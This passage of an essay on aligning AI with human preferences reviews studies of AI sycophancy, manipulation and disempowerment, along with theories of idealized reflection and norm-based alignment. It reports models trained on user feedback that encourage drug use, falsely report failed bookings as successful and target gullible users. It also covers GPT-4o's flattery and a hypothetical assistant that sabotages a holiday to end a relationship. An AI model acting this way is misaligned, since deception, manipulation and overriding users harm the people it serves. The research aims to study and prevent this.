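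Carroll and colleagues' model also assumes that the designers know every reward function and how each action changes the person, which no real designer does. It can represent a preference about preferences, such as Bob's wish not to become a conspiracy theorist, only through the rewards he assigns to actions. Representing such preferences directly might rule out some objectionable cases, but it would also give the different versions of Bob something else to disagree about. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly optimistic. People often help friends through changes of mind in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of which self has authority.

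### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce harmful influence. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it on the simulated users' thumbs up and thumbs down, then repeated the process with the new version.

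Some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and others were unsure whether to try it. A third group asked about politics, and a fourth wanted to book a ticket through a tool that returned an error they couldn't see. The original model almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and theft, left out the risks when users were undecided, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded.

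In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also ran the drug and theft conversations with a mixed population. Only 2% of these users rewarded bad behaviour, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The targeting also worked when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because those tests rarely resemble a conversation with one of the 2%.

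The team's remedies helped only in some cases. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. The team also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it began talking users out of the trip instead, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

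Most of these results show manipulation of feedback rather than a change in what people want. The users who wanted encouragement already wanted it when they arrived, and the failed bookings involved plain deception. The undecided users come closest to Bob. The trained model made them much more likely to go ahead, and they gave better ratings after a good experience. But Williams and colleagues programmed them to have that experience, and concede that this is unrealistic. The experiments also don't confirm the prediction about longer horizons. Training with up to ten steps became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than training with one or two. The team blames its training method, which may be right, but the slow reshaping of a person's preferences is still a prediction.

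In April 2025, five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. Because this is the company's own diagnosis and several changes were made at once, it is weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be. But it does show that users can approve of a model in a short trial even when it has a problem that the company later considers serious enough to withdraw it.

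### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common it was in eleven models. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but when the models took a clear position, they sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. When given statements that described harmful actions, such as deceiving somebody, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

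The team then ran two experiments to see how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute and imagined being the person in the wrong. They saw an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to endorse people's actions either about as often as commercial models did or much less often.

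| Difference made by the flattering AI, on 7-point scales | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Science*, expanded to three experiments with 2,405 people. They reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

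Unlike the simulations, these experiments randomly assigned real people to each model, so they are good evidence that flattery changes what people are willing to do. The effect was smaller when participants discussed their own disputes, as one would expect, since they already had a view. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. But both experiments compared a flattering model with a less flattering one, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattery hardening people's views and how much from the other model softening them. Participants reported their intentions right after the conversation, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasted or whether anybody later regretted it.

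The ratings matter for the choice among Carroll's objectives because they all came from people whom the AI had already influenced. Training a model on such ratings lets people's later selves judge the advice, and someone who has just been told they were right all along will probably think the advice was good.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team studied three problems, which they call forms of disempowerment: people come to believe things that are false, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so the team mainly measured the *potential* for each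 problem, such as when Claude confirms a delusion, judges whether somebody's partner is a bad person, or writes every message in a courtship. One language model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. When people handed decisions or actions over to Claude, they most often did so about a personal relationship, followed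 by work and careers. The accountant's conversations would therefore be riskier than the average suggests.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed somebody adopting a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed somebody acting against their own values. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following Claude's advice don't always return to the same conversation to say so.

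To see whether users had approved, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | Much lower |

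People who sent messages that Claude had written for them, often to partners or relatives, sometimes regretted it immediately. The researchers report phrases such as "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, though some ended relationships or lost money as a result. The regret in the last row partly reflects how the researchers identified those cases, since expressions of regret were one of the signs they used.

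Regret is therefore a poor test of harmful influence. It works when the person soon sees the consequences, as when an ex-partner replies to a message, but it fails when the influence has also changed the standards the person would judge it by. Some of these users, for example, had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and like Bob, they were satisfied.

High ratings do not establish that users prefer to lose control of their lives. Users did not see an alternative reply to the same message, so a high rating may only mean that they found a long personal conversation helpful. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may want to defer, which is often reasonable, as with a doctor. The proportion of worrying conversations among the rated ones rose during 2025, but the team could not tell whether this was due to new models, different users or greater willingness to confide.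 The definition of harm also assumes that people have values of their own from which they can depart. This is plausible for broad values but less clear for a preference formed during the conversation, since there may be no earlier preference for it to contradict.

A reward model doesn't necessarily favour whatever users approve of. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited bad behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then selected the replies that scored highest on one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model neither reflected users' apparent preference for them nor corrected the problem. However, the method of classifying replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

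The study also cannot show that longer use of AI leaves people worse off overall, because it covered single conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 that tested longer use, and neither found a lasting benefit to well-being.

### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and that designers should therefore limit how they do it. They call their approach *Constructive Alignment*. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only by means that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

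- Inner coherence: the system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against each other beyond some limit.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not, looking back, wish too strongly that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
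- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraints are more useful together than separately. Looking back as a conspiracy theorist, Bob would endorse everything the system did, so reflective endorsement alone has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity would protect him, provided that the theories are false and the system can tell. Inner coherence alone would allow an assistant to settle the accountant's conflict between work and friends by making her stop caring about her friends. Bounded influence is meant to prevent that, and Kanwal and Tran express it as follows:

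gap(t) = d(expected θ at time t with the system, expected θ at time t under the baseline)

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every step

Here d is some measure of distance between preferences, and the baseline is a comparison case, such as little or no intervention. B is the limit on the system's total influence, and δ is the limit on its influence at any one step.

Suppose the strength of the accountant's preference for teaching, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.50 without the assistant. With the assistant, it rises to 0.52 in the first week, 0.56 in the second and 0.60 in the third, then stays there. The weekly gaps are 0.02, 0.06 and then 0.10 from the third week on. If the weekly limit δ is 0.15, the assistant never reaches it. If the total limit B is 0.5, the assistant exceeds it in week seven, when the gaps add up to 0.58, even though her preference has not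 changed since week three.

That is an odd result for a rule meant to allow gradual change. Because the sum counts the whole gap again at every step, any lasting change will eventually use up the budget, even one she is glad of. Kanwal and Tran present the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but it caps how far she is from the baseline at any moment, so an assistant could move her by 0.14 in a single afternoon and still comply. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare this week's gap with last week's. These faults look repairable, and Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a sketch.

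A harder problem is that averages can hide influence. The formula compares expected preferences, so a policy that is equally likely to push her strongly towards teaching or strongly away from it can leave the average unchanged and appear to have no influence. Averaging over many users to estimate the gap can hide influence in a similar way. If an assistant shifts 2% of users by 0.5 and doesn't affect the rest, the average shifts by only 0.01. A developer who checked only that average would miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

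### Who would set the limits, and how could anyone measure them?

Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the measure of distance and the baseline as open research questions, and say that each depends partly on a moral judgement. They suggest that the baseline for a school might be a human tutor, since a good tutor changes some students' interests. They accept that for somebody with an addiction, comparison with no intervention would protect the wrong thing. They also think the requirements should become stricter as a system becomes more persistent, personal and influential.

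Developers could set the tolerances, but those who set them low may lose customers, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering model and were more willing to return to it. Letting users decide would respect their differences. The accountant might reasonably allow an assistant to change her views about careers but not about her marriage. But if she sets the limit at the start and cannot change it, she is held to what she wanted then, as with initial reward. If she can raise it at any time, a persuasive assistant may talk her into doing so. Delaying any increase would help, as would asking her when she hasn't just been talking to the assistant. A regulator could require companies to measure and publish their systems' influence, but it would struggle to set one limit that suits both a tutor and a shopping assistant.

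A company could in principle measure how its system changes what people want by randomly giving some users a different version, or none, and comparing the groups over several months. Kanwal and Tran cite a study of this kind from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. For preferences that nobody can observe directly, they suggest comparing the choices people make in the same situation. For example, a researcher could offer both groups the same set of jobs and see whether the assistant's users choose differently.

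Such a trial would estimate the effect on a group, since nobody can observe the same accountant both with and without the assistant. Researchers would need large samples to detect changes in small groups of vulnerable users, and would have to know which groups to look for. The answers would also depend on how researchers asked the questions, and asking the accountant about teaching every month might make her more likely to apply.

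## Should AI serve what people would want after ideal reflection?

If the accountant's wants are unreliable before an assistant influences her and suspect afterwards, the assistant could instead act on her idealised preferences, the well-informed and well-reasoned wants on Gabriel's list. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this privileges the best-informed version of her. The proposal accepts Bau's claim that people don't know what they want, but assumes that there is something they would want after ideal reflection, and that a capable enough system could work it out.

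### Ideal advisers

Philosophers developed the idea as an account of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces its appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected in some way to what motivates her, and that her motives improve when she knows more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

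Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly imagines the facts relevant to a desire, at moments when she can take them in. The desire is rational if it would survive this process. The accountant's wish to teach fails the test if it would fade once she had properly imagined marking thirty exercise books every Sunday night.

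But what a fully informed person wants may not suit the actual person. The accountant could use a book about teaching, while a fully informed self who already knew everything about teaching would have no use for one. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem by using what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, would want him to drink clear fluids.

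Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), used the same structure to explain what people have reason to do. He added that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Brandt and Railton don't need that claim, but if he is right, building an AI system would be much easier, because it wouldn't matter whose ideal self the system consulted.

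None of them was writing instructions for an AI assistant. A theory of what is good for the accountant can be true even if nobody ever finds out what her ideal adviser would recommend, but an assistant has to act on an answer.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of what people would want after ideal reflection as the goal for a superintelligent AI acting for all of humankind. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for B.

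To *extrapolate* a volition, the system starts from a model of Fred's mind and predicts what he would want under four improvements:

- He knows more, such as which box holds the diamond.
- He thinks faster, so he sees whatever another week's thought would have shown him.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
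- He has "grown up farther together" with other people, because people change their minds in company, and a prediction of Fred alone in a padded cell would miss that.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the result.

| Measure | Meaning | In the accountant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the result is | Half the ways she might think it over end in teaching, and half in finance |
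| Muddle | How far her wants contradict each other | Whichever job she has, she would want the other |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to her now | She would agree at once to get the certificate first, but might find a much wiser self's plans incomprehensible |

*Coherent* means that the system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that, after extrapolation, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The system would then act on the shared wish about paperclips and not try to settle the disagreement about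 toppings.

*The self-unalignment problem* considers this the right sort of goal but far from anything an engineer could write as a training objective. The objections below are partly about whether anyone could turn it into one.

### Can one adviser know enough?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. His main argument goes roughly like this:

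1. To rank the accountant's possible lives, her adviser must know what each of them is like to live.
2. Some of those lives depend on not knowing what the others are like.
3. Someone who knows what all of them are like cannot also know, from the inside, what that ignorance is like.
4. So no adviser has all the information that the ranking requires.

Sobel doubts that one person could experience and compare all the lives she might lead. Someone who remembers city life can't experience what it is like to be an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Living the lives one after another doesn't help, because memories of earlier lives change the later ones. An accountant's first day of teaching is no longer a first if she remembers teaching in another life. Wiping her memory between lives would fix that, but then she couldn't compare them, and restoring all the memories at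 the end may only leave her with the conflicting views of her former selves. Sobel also worries that an adviser used to near-perfect understanding might see her ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which defends a one-person version of his proposal against Sobel. He argued that a system could keep a model of how the accountant would experience each life, without living any of them, and evaluate them all with her present values. It would then forget nothing, and the order wouldn't matter. This would also stop it from taking an addict's enthusiasm for heroin as a reason to supply heroin. Yudkowsky thinks the adviser who recommends death mistakenly treats everything below her own level as a loss, and people feel losses about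 twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser that evaluated outcomes instead would see any improvement in the accountant's life as a gain.

That deals with the memory problems and probably with the morbid adviser. But it relies on the accountant's present values to judge experiences she has never had, and she may not yet have formed the values needed to judge them.

It also doesn't answer Rosati (1995), who argued that people's characters shape how facts affect them. A patient person and an impatient one can watch the same lesson and want different things afterwards. To appreciate every life open to the accountant, her adviser would need traits that she lacks, and it is then unclear why such a different person's advice should count as hers. Sobel makes a related point in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), writing that the limits that idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping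 our capacity to value". For example, the accountant values a free evening partly because she gets tired, and an adviser who never gets tired would know about her tiredness without experiencing it.

### Do different paths lead to the same place?

Even if some mind could hold all the information, Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that this would settle what anyone should want. His argument has three premises:

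1. What is valuable for the accountant is whatever she would want after ideal reflection, and nothing else makes it so.
2. There are several ways of reflecting with an equal claim to be ideal, and they may leave her wanting different things.
3. There is no further fact about what is valuable for her that could show which way is right, because the first premise rules it out.

If all three are true, there may be no answer to what the accountant ideally wants. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. The accountant wants to teach partly because she wants to be useful, so she may end up preferring the finance salary if ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and teaching if it doesn't. She would expect the novel to corrupt her before she read it, but afterward she would say that it had improved her judgment.

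She could choose the method of reflection herself, but she may be as torn about that as she is about her career. She could also choose badly, such as by picking a method that fixes her beliefs before she has learned much. Leaving the choice to her ideal self is circular, and it isn't enough for a method to produce someone who approves of it, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Reflection also has no natural end. If ten copies of her thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies would presumably be better.

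The second premise is partly empirical. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral puzzles, including a version of the disease problem. The wording and order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers as much as those of other academics. Making them pause to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected. A short pause is much less than ideal reflection, but the result makes it harder to assume that reflection removes the influence of where people happen to start.

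Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He points to how much people's moral ideas have improved over a few thousand years, and on race within living memory. This is some evidence of convergence, but societies that trade, intermarry and read each other's books would probably come to agree on many things even if reflecting in isolation would have led them to different conclusions.

### Experiences that change the judge

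In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. A childless person cannot decide whether to have a child by imagining parenthood, because she doesn't know what it would be like for her, and becoming a parent may change her values.

This is also a problem for an ideal adviser. If she has had the experience, she judges by the standards it gave her. If she hasn't, she lacks information the theory requires her to have. Yudkowsky's system predicts the experience but keeps the old values, so it favours the person as they were before the experience.

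You could instead consult people who have already made a change, but the change may have altered the standards they judge it by. Suppose nine out of ten accountants who became teachers are glad they did. Their testimony is less reassuring in light of Paul's example, in which all your friends have become vampires and love it. They recommend it sincerely, but by vampire standards, so their satisfaction has the same defect as Bob's satisfaction with conspiracy theories. Paul suggests deciding such cases by asking whether you want to discover who you would become.

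The objection covers fewer choices than it may seem. Changing jobs transforms most people less than having a child does, and if broad values are as steady as the evidence suggests, the accountant will probably judge her second year of teaching by standards she would recognise now. Reports from accountants who became teachers are therefore decent evidence for her, whereas reports from vampires would not be for someone deciding whether to become one.

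### Being overruled by a wiser self

Kulveit's holiday-planning assistant applies this proposal when it books a horrible trip to provoke a break-up. It reasons that after longer reflection, the user would realise that they stay with their partner only because they fear living alone, and that moving into Pete's place for a while would cure that fear. Even if the assistant is right, most people would still think it had done something outrageous.

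One explanation is that the reflection is part of what makes the decision the user's own. The simulated user chose to leave after working through the fear of living alone, while the real user still has that fear and gets a ruined holiday and a row. Railton's version helps because it is based on what the wiser self would want *for* the frightened one. A kind adviser might suggest a nice hotel and a long talk with Pete, but one who thought the horrible hotel would work better could still recommend it.

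The diamond example also shows that a theory of what is good for someone doesn't establish who may bring it about. Yudkowsky notes that someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him learn from his mistake. Fred's volition for the diamond doesn't show which of these is acceptable.

A defender would say that the assistant has extrapolated badly, because almost anyone, on reflection, would want not to have a machine arrange their break-up. Yudkowsky's formula allows for this by including how people would want their wishes to be extrapolated. This reply works well for most people, but it makes the user's protection depend on the same prediction that went wrong, and the assistant can't check that prediction with the user without giving up the scheme.

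Yudkowsky writes in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He thinks that in everyday life a helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He says that different precautions apply to a superintelligence. An AI assistant that plans holidays seems much closer to the everyday helper than to a superintelligence.

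### How far do the replies go?

Many of these difficulties come from requiring the reflection to be perfect. An assistant could instead correct only plain factual errors and allow for another week's thought. This partial idealisation avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections, because learning that the training year is unpaid doesn't turn the accountant into a different person. It also largely avoids overruling her, since she would agree as soon as she heard the facts. But it doesn't tell her what teaching would be like, so Paul's objection still applies, and a week's thought could still lead her to different conclusions.

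Giving people the facts also corrects fewer of their mistakes than one might hope. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which people seem to be wrong about what they value, and only one is a simple factual mistake, a man who loves a robot puppy because he believes it is conscious. The others involve problems such as weakness of will, hidden motives and conflicting principles. If the accountant's family convinced her she could never manage a classroom, a list of facts may not change her mind.

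One could go further in small steps, with each version of the accountant approving the next, but today's accountant might still reject some of those steps. If there is an independent 5% chance that today's accountant would reject any given step, the chance that she would accept all twenty steps is only 36%.

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied partial idealisation to groups. He suggested recording small groups of citizens as they deliberate about questions of value, training a language model to imitate them, and running the model on new questions. He presented this as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. Researchers could check the model by comparing its predictions with what real groups conclude, and by running the same discussion in many different orders to see whether the conclusion changes. They would have no such check on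 a prediction of what a group would conclude after a century.

The natural answer to Carlsmith's argument is to act only where the different paths of reflection agree. Suppose an assistant could simulate a hundred reasonable ways for the accountant to think over her career. If 55 end in teaching and 45 in finance, it should leave the choice to her. If 97 reject resigning before she has the money for the training year, it can advise her against resigning with some confidence. Yudkowsky's design works this way, and the system is supposed to stop rather than guess when the results are too chaotic. Carlsmith accepts that this can rule out a good deal, such as spending his resources on eating bricks, which hardly any plausible version of him would want.

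However, agreement between simulations tells us less if their paths are similar. If all hundred include six months of conversation with the same flattering assistant, their agreement may simply reflect its influence. There may also be little agreement on the questions that matter most. Carlsmith questioned in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) whether people's shared biology is enough to keep their values close together under extreme reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also doubted that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, and put more hope in bargaining between groups that partly agree.

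When the paths disagree, the assistant can try to keep her options open. Yudkowsky wanted distant, incomprehensible future selves to have much more power to forbid than to command. If there is an 80% chance that they will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, that may be a reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but it isn't a reason to make people eat them. These rules are the part of his proposal that best answers the objections, but he made them optional two days after drafting them, because correcting the programmers' first attempt might be too hard for a system that always needed broad agreement.

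The accountant might keep her options open by working as a supply teacher for a term while her firm holds her job. This is the best available response to Paul because she would learn from the experience itself, although it might change her before she decides. This approach works badly for choices that nobody can try out or reverse, such as having a child.

Carlsmith's own solution is to treat his possible future selves as advisers whom he can consult and ignore, so they cannot overrule him and it matters little if they disagree. But an assistant that only reports their advice is helping someone reflect with their current preferences rather than serving their idealised ones. The argument that deferring to ideal reflection carries no risk holds only for someone with no firm convictions to lose. Its proponents say that a person gains if the paths of reflection converge, and that if they don't,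 no outcome is more correct than any other. The accountant might sensibly defer about pensions, where she has no view, but refuse to defer about whether her work should be useful to anyone.

Waiting also has a downside. If she must answer the training college by Friday and her reflective selves are split 55 to 45, an assistant that does nothing until they agree will keep her in finance.

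## Could AI be aligned with norms or values in place of preferences?

A good careers adviser could help the accountant before Friday without knowing what she would want after ideal reflection. The adviser would tell her what the training year costs, ask what worries her, admit that the decision is close and leave it to her. Those are the standards of the job, and an adviser can meet them even when the client has no settled preference. Several proposals would have AI systems aim to meet standards like these, which don't depend on first working out what the user wants.

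### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who named and criticised the four preferentist theses, think an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. This is less demanding than Gabriel's target of doing what is morally right, because each system needs a standard only for its own role.

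They suggest that a good assistant would do the following:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that her wishes in one setting carry over to another.
- When her options are hard to compare, it doesn't pretend to know which is better, and helps her make an informed choice.
- It respects the values behind her requests, which can matter more than the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
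- It respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting somebody, and refuse to help if asked.

Unlike a reward model, an assistant that follows these norms can leave teaching and finance unranked and still be doing its job well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already align models with norms while describing the work as alignment with preferences. A labeller who decides which reply is more helpful or truthful is judging it against a standard, not reporting what she would like for herself. The reward model learns the standard from her choices. This explains why developers can use labellers who know nothing about the accountant. But it doesn't make the labels more reliable, since a labeller can be as unsure about which reply is more helpful as about which she prefers.

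Everyone the system affects would negotiate the standards, though some people might have more say than others. Copyright holders, for example, could veto the copying of their work even if most users would enjoy the results, and judgements about harm could give extra weight to the people most exposed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on how to rank every outcome, and that self-interested companies have reason to accept rules that also benefit them.

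Where no real negotiation takes place, the system could follow norms that people *would* agree to. This brings back some of the difficulty with ideal reflection, because somebody has to predict the result of a fair negotiation that never happened. That should be easier than predicting what humankind would want after growing up together, because the question is much narrower. But the norms also require the assistant to permit only acceptable changes in a user's values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what good assistance requires. The assistant also still has to learn what each user wants, because the norms govern only how it uses what it learns.

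An assistant's role also includes many tasks, and if it earned a separate reward for each and tried to maximise the total, it could gain by steering users towards the easier ones. It might nudge the accountant to ask for help with spreadsheets, which it does well, rather than with her career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant clear preferences about how to do each task but none about which tasks she brings. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

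### Values drawn out in interviews

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, proposes asking people about their values and building the alignment target from their answers. Its paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* defines a value as something people look for when making a choice and care about beyond its practical use. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open and wants it to be quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the wish for quiet reflects a value.

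A chatbot interviews each participant about choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. It then writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. The cards distinguish values that share a name. One card about honesty might list the strength of the evidence, and another might list ways the other person could misread the words. If the accountant described helping a junior colleague, her card might list moments when somebody finally understands.

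Two cards can support different answers to the same question, so the researchers needed a way to order them. They had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether that person had become wiser. The new value counts as wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the earlier value there, because the new one captures what mattered about the earlier one or balances it with something else. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the researchers link the two cards, and the resulting network is the moral graph.

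For example, participants thought that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both values aim at a sense of achievement. They didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages, to find the leading values. It passes support along the links, so if people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the first judgement also counts toward D.

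The team tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave who plays on his computer and won't do his homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

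Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. They also rated the process above pol.is, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements, which the team tested with separate groups. The graph showed some sign of picking out relevant experience. Among 60 interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As votes accumulated, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

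These figures show that people found the process fair, but not that the winning values are wise. They also don't show that a model would give better advice by following those values, since the researchers left training a model for later work. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the judgements of wisdom ran in a circle, but this is limited evidence of consistency because the graph links at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values, and GPT-4 helped to select which pairs to compare.

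The researchers also tested whether values collected for one prompt applied to the others. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own prompt and 38.3% of those from other prompts. They take this as evidence that the values generalise. It might also mean that the cards are too general for the prompt to make much difference.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The disease problem shows how much a description can affect people's answers. The researchers could test for this by giving half the participants a story in which a parent moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also called that parent wiser, the votes would be measuring how persuasive GPT-4's stories are. The researchers accept that the stories could sway people, and hope to replace GPT-4's stories with real accounts from participants.

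The interviews can also change what people say. In one transcript in the paper, a participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. After asking about her own past, the chatbot gave her a "Religious Adherence" card, about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, although the researchers were collecting cards for a shared target. She accepted it, but only for fellow Christians.

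She had made a claim about what is right for everybody, and the interview turned it into a personal value that could coexist with other people's. That makes agreement easier to reach, partly by leaving out what people disagreed about. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but some participants who felt well represented may have misunderstood what they were approving.

### Axioms and a fixed floor

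Rodemann and colleagues think people are better at stating rational rules than at following them, so they would align AI with axioms chosen in advance, an approach they call prescriptive alignment. Their main example is transitivity. If the accountant prefers teaching to finance and finance to part-time bookkeeping, she should prefer teaching to bookkeeping. Most people accept this rule but often break it, especially when they have many options, and a system that imitates their choices will copy these mistakes. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that infers whatever preferences follow from a person's earlier answers instead of asking about them.

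This works well for lapses, but less well for someone with no ranking. Suppose the accountant would choose teaching over finance, finance over bookkeeping, and bookkeeping over teaching. The method stops after two answers, so the result depends on which two questions the accountant answers.

| Questions asked | Her answers | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or finance? Finance or bookkeeping? | Teaching, finance | Teaching, finance, bookkeeping |
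| Finance or bookkeeping? Bookkeeping or teaching? | Finance, bookkeeping | Finance, bookkeeping, teaching |
| Bookkeeping or teaching? Teaching or finance? | Bookkeeping, teaching | Bookkeeping, teaching, finance |

Each version puts a different career first, and none includes the question that would have revealed the circle in her answers. The axiom shows that her answers are inconsistent, but not which one to change. An assistant could use the axiom better by pointing out the circle and asking her about it.

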